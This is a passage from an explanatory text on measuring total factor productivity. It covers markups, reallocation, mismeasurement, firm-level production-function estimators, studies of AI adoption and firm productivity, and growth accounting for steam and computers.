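TFP growth = 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2 per cent

although nobody is translating any faster. If the client leaves and business shrinks by 10 per cent, TFP appears to fall by 2 per cent. Treating the agency's profit as income from capital, as the official method does, would not help, since its capital has not changed in either case.

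Hall used this reasoning in reverse to estimate markups from productivity data. He studied how output changed after shifts in military spending and the price of oil, assuming that neither affects an industry's true productivity growth. If measured TFP still rises when military orders increase, the income shares must be too low. He found prices well above marginal cost in some American industries. During booms, these industries produced much more with only a little more labour and sold the extra output for more than the added inputs cost.

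Unrecorded effort would produce the same pattern, so Hall may have mistaken some hard work for market power in his first estimates. Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Aggregate Productivity and Aggregate Technology*, find only small markups in the average industry. Hall returned to the question in *Using Empirical Marginal Cost to Measure Market Power in the US Economy* (2018), with better data on 60 industries. The typical gap between price and marginal cost was 15 per cent of the price, which puts prices about 18 per cent above marginal cost. These estimates are rough. The estimated gap was negative in 30 per cent of the industries, which cannot be right, and unrecorded intangibles can also distort it.

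In the official American figures, market power makes labour's share too low and capital's too high. The direction of the resulting error in TFP growth depends on which input is growing faster. In a boom, hours usually grow faster than capital, so the figures understate input growth and overstate TFP growth. Over decades, capital has grown faster, so they understate TFP growth. From 1987 to 2025, capital input grew by 3.4 per cent a year and labour input by 1.4 per cent. If labour's true weight were 0.68 rather than 0.63, TFP would have grown by about 0.1 percentage points a year more than the official figure.

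### Movement between firms

Aggregate TFP can rise without any firm changing how it works. Imagine an economy with two firms of 50 people each, all of whom earn $200 a day. Each person adds $240 of output a day at the first firm, which has market power, and $200 at the second. Total output is $22,000 a day. If five people move from the second firm to the first, output rises by $200, or 0.9 per cent, while total hours stay the same. An analyst with only aggregate data would record the increase as TFP growth.

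Basu and Fernald show that this happens over the business cycle. If makers of durable goods such as cars have larger markups than other firms and expand more in booms, a boom moves workers and machines to places where they add more value. Differences in pay for the same kind of work have a similar effect. When they allowed for these markups and movements in 34 industries, the remaining technology series had almost no correlation with changes in inputs, even without a correction for effort.

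Reallocation also affects TFP growth in the long run. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, attribute the US lead in productivity partly to how easily new firms enter and labour and capital move to better uses. They think a decline in this movement, along with less innovation, helps explain why TFP has grown slowly since 1970. A country's TFP growth could therefore be weak even if its best firms kept inventing at the same rate.

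### Errors in the data

The residual also includes any measurement errors. Hulten illustrates the hardest of these with two economies that start out identical. In one, producers learn to make twice as many goods from the same inputs. In the other, they make the goods twice as useful, so people are willing to trade two old ones for one new one. People in both economies are equally well off, but a statistician who counts physical units will find that TFP has doubled in the first and stayed the same in the second.

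Counting usefulness would treat the two alike, but usefulness is much harder to observe. In 1996 an official commission estimated that statisticians had overstated American consumer price inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year because they had missed improvements in quality. Hulten shows that applying the same correction to all prices back to 1774 lowers average American income in that year from $765 to $202 in 1992 prices, which he finds dubiously low. This limits how much missed quality one can plausibly add to past growth.

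Other errors come from inputs that nobody pays for. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a recorded menu needs fewer paid hours, so its measured productivity rises. Its customers wait longer on the line, but no productivity account includes their time. According to Martin and Riley, multinational companies also distort TFP because they may report output in one country and the inputs that produced it in another. Measured TFP is then too high in the first country and too low in the second.

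### When technology counts as capital

So far the residual has contained things other than technology. It can also leave technology out.

An oven that bakes twice as fast for the old price is an example of embodied technical change. If the deflator captures the improvement, the new oven leaves the bakery's TFP unchanged. If it also takes no more labour and materials to build than an old one, the gain appears in the oven maker's TFP, because the maker now produces the equivalent of two old ovens from the inputs for one. If the ovens are imported, the gain does not appear in the bakery's country. A better baking schedule, by contrast, is disembodied technical change and raises the bakery's TFP.

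A deflator that misses the improvement understates both the oven maker's output and the bakery's capital. In a closed economy the two errors partly offset each other, and Hulten notes that they cancel exactly in one special case of steady growth. Estimates of how much of the American residual reflects embodied change vary widely. Hulten's figure is about 20 per cent for manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. Edward Wolff found roughly twice that for the whole economy over the same years. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell, who deflated investment by the price of consumer goods, arrived at 58 per cent for 1954 to 1990.

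Now suppose the oven maker spent $1 million on research to design the faster oven. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts research as capital, so the research has a user cost, say $200,000 a year. If it earns the oven maker exactly that much each year and benefits no one else, its contribution as capital accounts for the whole gain. TFP does not rise at the bakery or the oven maker, even though bread now bakes in half the time.

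If rival oven makers learn from the design and gain another $100,000 a year without paying for it, that gain does enter TFP. It is a spillover, a benefit to people who did not bear the cost. Hulten therefore interprets TFP, to the extent that it reflects innovation at all, as the gains from innovation that come free, which economists often call "manna from heaven". These include spillovers from other people's research as well as ingenuity that nobody had to finance.

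In some theories of growth, the residual equals the benefits that capital brings to firms other than its owners. Suppose each 1 per cent increase in capital, defined broadly enough to include knowledge, raises other firms' output by a total of 0.1 per cent on top of what its owners gain. If such capital grows by 5 per cent a year, the residual will be 0.5 per cent a year. Better measurement of capital would not eliminate this residual, contrary to what Jorgenson and Griliches hoped in 1967, because it comes from benefits that the owners of capital do not receive.

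The amounts that move out of TFP in this way are large enough to matter. American capital input grew by 2.7 per cent in 2024, and research and development contributed 0.7 percentage points of that. Capital has a weight of about 0.37, so research and development added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to output growth, in a year when TFP outside farming grew by 1.5 per cent.

Growth accounting attributes some of the effects of even a costless improvement to capital. Suppose better methods raise output per worker by 3 per cent a year, and firms invest enough for capital per worker to keep pace. With capital's share at one-third, the equation attributes 1 point of growth to capital and 2 to TFP. Yet without the better methods, the extra investment would not have paid and growth would have stopped. When Hulten credited technical change with the investment that followed from it, its share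 of American output growth in 1948–66 rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A similar adjustment for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan raised TFP's share from about one-third to nearly a half, which weakens the argument that these economies grew mainly by accumulating capital. Baily and colleagues likewise regard investment in equipment and skills as largely a consequence of TFP growth, though in their view policy affects how strongly firms respond.

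### The case for the residual

Basu and Fernald argue against dropping the residual and reporting only a corrected measure of technology. In the economy where five people changed firms, the extra $200 a day was real output that someone could consume or invest, and nobody had to work more to produce it. For anyone interested in living standards, productivity should include that output even though it did not come from technology.

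They show that the argument holds more generally. Output growth measures how much more people can consume or save. Wages and rents measure what people give up to supply labour and capital, even when market power prevents those payments from matching what the inputs add to production. Subtracting the growth in inputs, valued at those payments, from output growth therefore gives a good approximation to the change in a typical household's welfare. This result requires excluding pure profit from the cost of capital in Solow's formula, but the change makes little difference when profits are small.

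The defence does not cover unrecorded effort. If people produce more because they work harder, they also get more tired, and a residual that doesn't account for the extra effort overstates their gain. Basu and Fernald set this problem aside by assuming that inputs are measured accurately. Hulten is more cautious about welfare and treats the residual as a measure of how much more an economy can produce. That capacity limits how well off people can be, but it does not show how well off they are.

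Which figure to use depends on the question. Testing whether a technology shock caused a boom requires the corrected series, because the boom itself may have caused the reallocation and extra effort. For measuring the growth of living standards over 20 years, the plain residual may be better, because swings in effort largely cancel out while gains from moving people to better jobs remain. Neither series corrects for a faulty deflator or a missing input. Hulten replies to critics who would replace the residual with more elaborate statistical models that "bad data are bad data regardless of how they are used", and those models start from the same prices and quantities.

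## How is productivity measured in individual firms?

Growth accounting takes the output elasticities of labour and capital from income shares. An economist with records from thousands of firms can estimate the elasticities instead, by comparing the output of firms that use different amounts of labour and capital. Part of the attraction is that firms need not have adjusted every input to its best level, which is rarely true of machines and buildings. The usual starting point is

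y = β₀ + βk × k + βl × l + ω + ε

where y, k and l are the logarithms of a firm's output, capital and labour, and βk and βl are the elasticities. The firm's productivity has two parts, neither of which appears in its accounts. Managers know about ω when they decide how many people to hire. It might reflect a good foreman or machines that rarely break down. They cannot foresee ε, which covers luck and errors in the records.

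### Why a simple regression goes wrong

Suppose two workshops make chairs with identical machines, and output in each rises with the square root of labour, so the true elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.5. The second has a better foreman and gets 10 per cent more chairs from the same inputs. An extra worker adds more output there, so its owner hires 121 people while the first's owner hires 100. The additional labour raises output by 10 per cent (the square root of 1.21 is 1.1) and the foreman raises it by another 10 per cent, so the second workshop makes 21 per cent more chairs than the first.

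An economist comparing the two workshops finds 21 per cent more labour and 21 per cent more output in one than in the other, and concludes that the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 1. The workshops then look equally productive, because the economist has credited the foreman's contribution to labour. This error is called simultaneity bias or transmission bias, and economists have known about it since Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described it in a 1944 paper.

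Leaving out firms that close causes a different error. Suppose productivity falls sharply at two workshops, one with a single saw and the other with fifty. The small one closes, but the large one stays open because it earns more by using its machines than it would by selling them for scrap. The small workshops that survive are therefore all fairly productive, while some of the large ones are not. An economist who studies only survivors will find that large firms produce less than their capital would suggest, and will underestimate capital's coefficient, βk.

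Comparing each firm only with its own past removes differences that never change, such as a good location. But *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) reports that this often produces implausibly low estimates of capital's effect on output. The method doesn't remove differences in productivity that change over time, and it makes errors in the data matter more. Differences in wages between firms could help if they were unrelated to productivity, but a firm that pays more may be hiring better workers.

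### Inferring productivity from what managers do

In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed using investment to infer the productivity that managers know about. If two workshops own the same machines and one orders many more, its managers probably expect it to be more productive. Economists call this a control function approach.

It relies on assumptions about timing. New machines take a year to arrive, so this year's capital reflects last year's decisions, while managers choose labour this year, knowing their current productivity. Productivity is partly predictable from the year before and partly a surprise. Among firms with the same capital, the more productive ones always invest more, and no other unobserved difference between firms affects investment. The estimate then takes four steps:

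1. Treat productivity as an unknown function of capital and investment, ω = h(k, i).
2. Substitute this into the first equation to get y = βl × l + Φ(k, i) + ε, where Φ combines β₀, βk × k and h. Regress output on labour and a flexible curve in capital and investment. The curve accounts for productivity, so the coefficient on labour should be βl. It does not reveal βk, because capital enters the curve both as an input and as a clue to productivity.
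3. Try a value for βk. Each value implies a level of productivity for every firm in every year. Predict this year's level from last year's and call the remainder the surprise. Since managers ordered this year's capital before the surprise, the two should be unrelated, and the right βk is the one that makes them so.
4. Estimate each firm's chance of staying open and include it in the prediction in step 3, to correct for the closure of unproductive firms.

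If βl = 0.6 and βk = 0.3, a workshop that uses 10 per cent more labour and 20 per cent more capital than a rival, and produces 15 per cent more output, has TFP about 3 per cent higher, since 15 − 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 3.

Many firms invest nothing in a given year, so economists cannot use investment to rank those firms by productivity. In 2003, James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin proposed using materials, fuel or electricity instead, which nearly every firm buys every year. The rest of the procedure is almost the same. Their version also allows the cost of installing new machines to differ between firms. It still requires that firms face the same wages and material prices, or that the economist can observe the differences.

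### What the first stage cannot identify

Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw in step 2. If managers choose labour and timber at the same time, knowing their capital and productivity, then two workshops with the same machines and timber purchases must have the same productivity, so they will also have hired the same number of people. Labour therefore does not vary once the regression holds capital and timber constant, and the regression cannot estimate its effect.

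Real data are never this tidy, so a computer will usually still produce an estimate. But the estimate is reliable only if labour varies for the right reason. Sick leave would work if it changed hours at random after managers had ordered the timber, and if the economist recorded the timber ordered rather than used. A long union dispute would not work, because managers would adjust their orders to it. Ackerberg and colleagues found only three sets of circumstances in which the estimate would be reliable, and doubted that they were realistic in many industries.

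They solve this by letting purchases of materials depend on labour as well as on capital and productivity. The first regression then only removes ε from output. The economist estimates both elasticities in the later stage, by requiring this year's surprise to be unrelated to this year's capital and last year's labour. This year's labour cannot be used because managers may have hired in response to the surprise. The new version also allows for hiring costs and lasting differences in wages between firms.

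This works for value added, but *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions* (Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers, 2020) shows that it fails for gross output, where materials are an input with their own elasticity. Suppose two workshops had the same capital, labour and productivity last year and face the same prices. They will buy different amounts of timber only if their productivity has since diverged. The one that buys more timber will make more chairs, but economists cannot tell from the data how much of the difference comes from the timber and how much from the productivity that led its managers to buy it.

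Gandhi and colleagues solve this problem by bringing back the growth accounting assumption for timber alone, so that its share of revenue equals its elasticity. They estimate how this share varies with a firm's inputs, subtract the contribution of materials from output, and use the timing of earlier decisions to estimate the rest. In data on Colombian and Chilean plants, a simple regression overestimated the elasticity for materials and underestimated those for labour and capital. It also tended to understate how much productivity differs between plants.

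The main version of their method assumes that firms cannot influence prices. If they can, timber's share of revenue is lower than its elasticity, as labour's share was at the translation agency.

### Revenue productivity and physical productivity

All these methods were designed for output measured in physical units, such as the number of chairs. Most firm data record sales in money, so economists divide sales by a price index for the whole industry. Productivity calculated this way is called revenue productivity, and it changes whenever a firm's own price moves differently from the index.

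Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 chairs a month and sells them at $100 each. After a magazine features the chairs, the owner can sell just as many at $110. Her inputs and output are the same as before, but if the industry price index is unchanged, her revenue productivity rises by 10 per cent. Suppose instead that she finds a way to make 1,250 chairs with the same inputs, but has to cut the price to $80 to sell them all. Her physical productivity rises by 25 per cent, while her revenue productivity does not change.

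| | Chairs | Price | Revenue | Physical productivity (start = 1) | Revenue productivity (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Higher price only | 1,000 | $110 | $110,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Better method, lower price | 1,250 | $80 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Counting chairs is not always better, because a count leaves out quality. If she charges $110 because the chairs are more comfortable, the higher price reflects that comfort.

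The problem also affects the elasticities. If a workshop has to cut its price to sell more, extra labour raises revenue by less than it raises output, so elasticities estimated from revenue reflect both technology and demand. According to *On the non-identification of revenue production functions*, a paper published by the Bank of England, when prices differ between firms the economist can separate technology from demand only by making assumptions about demand. Ideally, those assumptions should differ between industries, which makes using one equation for all of them much less convenient.

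New software that helps a firm set higher prices can raise its revenue productivity as much as software that helps it waste less timber, but only cutting waste lets the firm make more from the same inputs.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

To estimate a technology's effect, economists usually calculate each firm's productivity and compare adopters with non-adopters, but the two groups also differ in other ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a representative US Census Bureau survey that 18 per cent of firms were using AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Those firms employed 32 per cent of workers, so large firms were much more likely to use AI. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but that could be because successful firms buy more AI.

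*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) takes a common approach to this problem in a study of more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. It measures each company's AI capability from AI terms in its annual report, its job advertisements and the AI assets in its accounts. It estimates TFP with a later version of the control function method and relates it to AI capability the year before, comparing each company with its own past. Greater AI capability was associated with higher productivity mainly in technical fields where patents already combined AI with the field's own technology.

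Comparing a company with its own past does not isolate the effect of AI if companies buy AI just as their prospects improve. Zeng and colleagues therefore also used an instrument, something that changes AI use but affects productivity in no other way. They chose the number of AI policies in force in the company's province, and their estimates became 10 to 20 times larger. They read this as a sign that the true effects are larger than the original estimates. But a province that promotes AI may also help its companies in other ways, and the estimate would include those benefits. The policies did not predict productivity at companies with no AI staff or assets, which is some evidence against this. Even so, listed companies are an unusual group, and company accounts measure revenue rather than physical output.

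Early AI adoption looks less favourable in official American data. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of factories. The survey covered about 28,500 plants, and 22.8 per cent of them used some form of AI in 2021, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026). This was before chatbots became widespread, and the technologies included machine vision, AI-enabled robots and software that predicts when equipment will need repair.

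McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI had higher value added when the analysis included few controls. The relationship disappeared once they controlled for size and industry, and turned negative when they also controlled for management practices and capital. They then tried two other ways of dealing with selection.

| Data | How the estimate handles selection | TFP difference for one standard deviation more AI use |
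|---|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 | Controls for size, industry, capital, management and other digital technology | −1.3% |
| Plants in 2021 | Instrument: the manager does not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier | About −44% |
| About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | Compares firms with their own past, assuming that none used AI in 2012 | About −2% |

The 44 per cent estimate should be read with caution because it rests on a small difference in AI use. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of expertise used only about 0.08 of a standard deviation more AI than the others. The method divides the productivity gap between the two groups by this number, so a gap of just under 5 per cent produces the estimate. If part of the gap had another cause, the division would magnify the error about twelvefold. To check for such a cause, McElheran and colleagues examined single-plant firms and workshops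 that make goods to order, two groups in which the manager's answer did not predict AI use. It did not predict productivity in either group, as expected if the answer is related to productivity only through AI use. They apply the 44 per cent only to plants on the margin of adopting, about 3 per cent of the sample, and not to the typical user.

They attribute the losses mainly to real disruption. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, and older plants dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. They calculate that dropping these routines explains about half of the TFP loss at plants at least 25 years old.

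Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster than other firms up to 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison includes only firms still operating in 2021. If the adopters with the worst losses had closed by then, the comparison overstates the benefit of AI, for the same reason that studying only surviving firms biases the estimate for capital.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found instead that adopting AI raised European firms' labour productivity by 4 per cent, with no fall in employment. It used a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, which counted big data analytics together with AI. The study matched each European firm to American firms of similar size, industry, investment and management, and used the American firms' rate of AI adoption as an instrument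 for the European firm's own adoption. This rules out the possibility that a European firm adopted AI because it was having a good year. The instrument is less convincing if the characteristics used for matching, such as good management, also raise productivity directly.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening. If capital deepening explains the whole gain, TFP has not changed, as when the baker bought more ovens and made more bread per hour. Their result therefore conflicts less with the American one than the difference in sign suggests.

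Other estimates are further apart. *Does AI boost firm productivity?* identified AI users among 62,525 Spanish firms from their websites and, again using an instrument, estimated that their value added was 48 per cent higher than that of comparable firms. This is total value added, so the difference may partly reflect firm size. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) matched AI adopters in Ireland with similar firms, followed both over time, and found average gains that were small, delayed and short-lived. Differences of a few per cent in either direction are easier to believe than ones near 50 per cent, which would mean that AI had transformed or severely damaged the affected firms within a few years.

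An instrument is more convincing when it comes from outside the firm. *Cloud Computing, ICT Investments and Productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) describes a British study that used the arrival of fibre broadband and a firm's distance from the telephone exchange to predict which firms adopted cloud computing. Adoption raised labour productivity at young firms but had only weak effects at established ones. Another British study that the paper reviews found that the cloud lowered productivity at first and raised it only after two to three years, which resembles the American pattern for AI.

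### Why firm estimates do not add up

Even a perfect comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would not show AI's effect on the whole economy, because the firms that use it may take sales from their rivals. Suppose ten workshops each sell 1,000 chairs. One starts using AI to target its advertising and sells 1,090, while each of the other nine sells 10 fewer. If no workshop changes its staff or machines, the adopter's productivity is now about 10 per cent higher than its rivals'. The industry still sells 10,000 chairs, although multiplying that gain by the adopter's one-tenth share of the industry would predict a 1 per cent rise in output.

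Spillovers cause the opposite error. If other firms copy what an adopter has learned, their productivity also rises, so the measured gap shrinks even though the total gain is larger. McElheran and colleagues found signs of this within companies. In their instrument-based estimate, labour productivity was 40 per cent higher at plants that did not use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. The figure is as uncertain as their other instrument-based estimates, but even a much smaller spillover would make non-adopting plants a poor benchmark.

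Adopters also spend money and time on things that their accounts do not record as investment. Suppose a workshop takes 10 of its 100 people off chair-making for a year to organise its data and redesign its production line. It makes fewer chairs with the same paid hours, so its measured TFP falls. If the accountant counted the new data and methods as output, some or all of the fall would disappear. Measured TFP may later rise too much, because the workshop is using data and methods that are not counted among its inputs. This pattern is called the productivity J-curve, and it can lower an economy's measured TFP as well as a firm's.

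Aggregating productivity across firms also requires weights. An unweighted average of firms' gains is a poor measure of the economy-wide gain if gains are concentrated in medium and large firms, as Aldasoro and colleagues found. If workers move from less productive firms to successful adopters, aggregate TFP can rise by more than the gains inside firms.

Comparing whole industries avoids part of the problem, because sales that one chair maker takes from another cancel out in the industry total. In a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They do not establish that AI was the cause, and industries already growing quickly may have adopted it first.

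## How is growth attributed to a technology such as steam or computers?

Economists use growth accounting to calculate how much a technology has added to the growth of a whole economy, which comparing firms that use it with firms that don't does not show. They treat the technology as a type of capital good, such as a steam engine or a computer, that one industry makes and many others use. They can then calculate how much the industry that makes it and the industries that use it each added to growth in output per hour.

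When computer makers become more efficient, the economy gets more computing power from the same labour and capital, so aggregate TFP rises. Economists call this the production effect. When other firms install the computers, their staff have more equipment to work with, and output per hour rises through capital deepening, which is the use effect. As formulas,

production effect = (industry's gross output ÷ total value added) × industry's TFP growth

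use effect = (income earned by the technology's capital ÷ total value added) × growth of that capital per hour worked

In a hypothetical country, computer makers have sales equal to 2 per cent of total value added, and their TFP grows by 15 per cent a year. The production effect is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 percentage points a year. If income from the computers in use is 1.5 per cent of national income, and the stock of them per hour worked grows by 20 per cent a year, the use effect is 0.015 × 20 = 0.3 points. Computers then contribute 0.6 points a year to growth in output per hour.

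TFP need not rise at the firms that buy computers, just as it did not rise when the baker bought more ovens. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) point out in *Raising the Speed Limit* that it rises at those firms only if there are spillovers from computer makers to users, or if statisticians have mismeasured the new equipment.

Most firms own their computers rather than rent them, so economists use the user cost to estimate the income that computers earn. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) put the user cost of a personal computer in 1997 at 68 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, the sum of a 4 per cent return, 30 per cent depreciation and a 34 per cent fall in price. Information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, made up only 3.4 per cent of the American stock of tangible capital in 1998 but provided 11.2 per cent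 of capital services because its user costs were so high, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh.

### Why economists can add up industry gains

The weight in the production effect is a Domar weight, named after the economist Evsey Domar. Domar weights should add up to more than one.

In a hypothetical economy with two companies, one makes chips and sells them for $40 million to the other, which builds computers and sells them to the public for $100 million. Total value added is $100 million, so the chip maker has a Domar weight of 0.4 and the computer maker a weight of 1. If the chip maker gets 10 per cent more chips from the same inputs, the extra chips are worth $4 million, and the economy can produce about 4 per cent more computers. If the computer maker gets 10 per cent more computers from the same chips, people and machines, output rises by 10 per cent. When both improve, output rises by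 about 14 per cent. Weighting the two gains by value added, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, would give only 10 per cent, because it would leave out the computer maker's better use of the chips it buys.

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that this sum gives the growth of aggregate TFP however complicated the links between suppliers and customers are, so an economist needs to know only each industry's sales and TFP growth. Hulten's theorem requires constant returns to scale, competitive markets and changes small enough that the weights stay about the same.

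Competition matters because an industry can use a productivity gain in different ways. The chip maker could keep making the same number of chips with fewer people and machines. Oliner and Sichel explain that total output rises either way, since the freed people and machines produce something else. In a competitive economy they add as much value in one industry as in another, so the economist does not need to know where they went. Where they went does matter if some firms have market power, as it did when five people moved to a firm where each of them added $240 a day instead of $200. Large improvements and supply bottlenecks can also make the theorem inaccurate.

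### Why steam contributed so little at first

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam contributed most to British productivity growth about a century later. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated steam's contribution with the method Oliner and Sichel had used for computers. The figures below come from the published version of that work, as given in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

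| Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth, percentage points a year | Production effect | Use effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed very little to growth before 1800 because it was a tiny part of the economy, not because it improved slowly. TFP in steam power grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent. But Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give steam a Domar weight of only 0.2 per cent in those years, and income from engines was 0.1 per cent of national income. The production effect was therefore 0.002 × 2.8, or less than 0.006 percentage points a year, and the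 use effect was 0.001 × 4.3, or about 0.004. Even if TFP in steam power had grown ten times as fast, the production effect would have been less than 0.06 points.

By 1830–60 the Domar weight had reached 3.4 per cent, by Bontadini and colleagues' figures. With that weight, TFP growth of 2.8 per cent a year would add almost 0.1 points, 17 times as much as before. (The early weight is approximate. In Crafts's table, 0.2 per cent is the total saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP, but dividing his production effect by his figure for TFP growth gives nearly the same weight.)

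Crafts had no accounts for a steam industry, so he inferred its TFP growth from the falling cost of power. Running one horsepower for a year cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices. British firms had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving of £3.90 per horsepower came to about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over the 40 years, stationary engines therefore contributed 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Steam railways account for the rest of the production effect.

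Steam's weight grew slowly because for decades steam power was often no cheaper than water power. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as its predecessor for the same power, but it worked at low pressure and still burned a lot of coal. In 1830, steam engines and water wheels each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. High-pressure engines became economic for textile mills only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills had almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services other than transport had hardly any. Railways grew faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 per cent of GDP.

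### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation economists came to call Solow's paradox. American firms had spent billions of dollars on computers, yet output per hour was growing only about half as fast as it had before the early 1970s.

Oliner and Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1994 that the apparent productivity paradox reflected unrealistic expectations. Like early steam engines, computers were improving quickly but were still a small part of the economy. In 1991–95 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, but it earned 1.4 per cent of income, so it added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth.

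Productivity growth then picked up. Oliner and Sichel (2000) broke down growth in output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector as follows.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computer hardware | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Use of software | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Use of communications equipment | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| TFP growth in computer making | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
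| TFP growth in chip making | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Labour composition | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| **Growth in output per hour, per cent** | **1.43** | **1.61** | **2.66** |

Growth in output per hour rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. More use of IT accounted for 0.46 points of the increase, and faster TFP growth in making computers, including the chips inside them, accounted for another 0.26. Together they explain about two-thirds of the acceleration, or nearly four-fifths if chips for other products count as IT. These figures include the use of software but don't measure its production separately, so any efficiency gains at software companies are part of TFP growth in all other industries.

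Chip makers' sales were only 0.9 per cent of business output in 1996–99, but Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in chip making grew by 45 per cent a year. They inferred this from the rapid fall in chip prices relative to the makers' costs, using the principle that Jorgenson and Griliches set out in 1967. Weak demand, such as that in Asia and Latin America in 1997–98, can also lower prices, but it should have squeezed profits as well. Profits at Intel, the largest chip maker, instead averaged 25 per cent of sales in 1996–99, up from 20 per cent in 1990–95. This favours rising efficiency as the explanation, though one company's profits are limited evidence.

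Jorgenson and Stiroh reached similar conclusions with a broader measure of the economy, which includes the services that people get from their own homes, cars and computers. They estimated that business use of IT added 0.40 percentage points a year to output growth in 1990–95 and 0.76 in 1995–98. Oliner and Sichel's estimates are 0.54 points in 1991–95 and 1.08 in 1996–99, so the contribution roughly doubled in both studies. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates are lower partly because business computers are a smaller share of the broader economy they measured.

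Smaller changes in method also affected the results. An earlier draft by Jorgenson and Stiroh put the contribution of computer hardware at 0.36 points in 1996–98, against Oliner and Sichel's 0.58, partly because it assumed that new equipment became productive only after a year. Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve, got 0.82 points for the same years by assuming that computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Their colleague Michael Kiley got minus 0.27 points for 1985–98 because he subtracted a large cost for the disruption of installing new machines. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the cost of installation, because it implied that spending on training and support would drop once the investment boom ended, even though old computer systems also need a lot of support.

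### Was the revival narrow or temporary?

Gordon (2000), in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*, accepted that computers had raised productivity growth but doubted that the gains were widespread or lasting. Output had been growing unusually fast, and Gordon estimated that when output grows 1 per cent more than its trend, hours rise by only about 0.75 per cent, so output per hour temporarily gains 0.25 per cent.

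Growth in output per hour rose by 1.35 percentage points between 1972–95 and 1995–99. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of this to the business cycle and 0.19 to changes in price measurement and the quality of labour. The use of computers accounted for 0.33 points, and faster TFP growth in making computers and their chips accounted for the remaining 0.29, which left nothing to be explained by faster TFP growth elsewhere. Gordon found that the trend in TFP growth had fallen in the 88 per cent of the private economy outside durable manufacturing, and concluded that Solow's paradox still held there.

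Growth accounting counts the normal benefits of computers as capital deepening, so a lack of faster TFP growth among computer users is not in itself evidence that computers were useless. A fall in their TFP growth is more troubling. The use effect rests on the assumption that a dollar invested in computers earns the same return, after depreciation and price changes, as a dollar invested in anything else. If computers earned less, the use effect would be too large and measured TFP growth among their users too low. Jorgenson and Stiroh also found slow productivity growth in finance and other services that relied heavily on IT, and little sign of spillovers to them, but they noted that the output of these industries is hard to measure.

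Gordon and his opponents disagreed mainly about the rise in TFP growth outside the IT industries, which was about 0.3 points in Oliner and Sichel's figures. Gordon regarded this rise as cyclical. Oliner and Sichel had replied to an earlier version of this argument that trend and cycle are hard to separate in the middle of an expansion.

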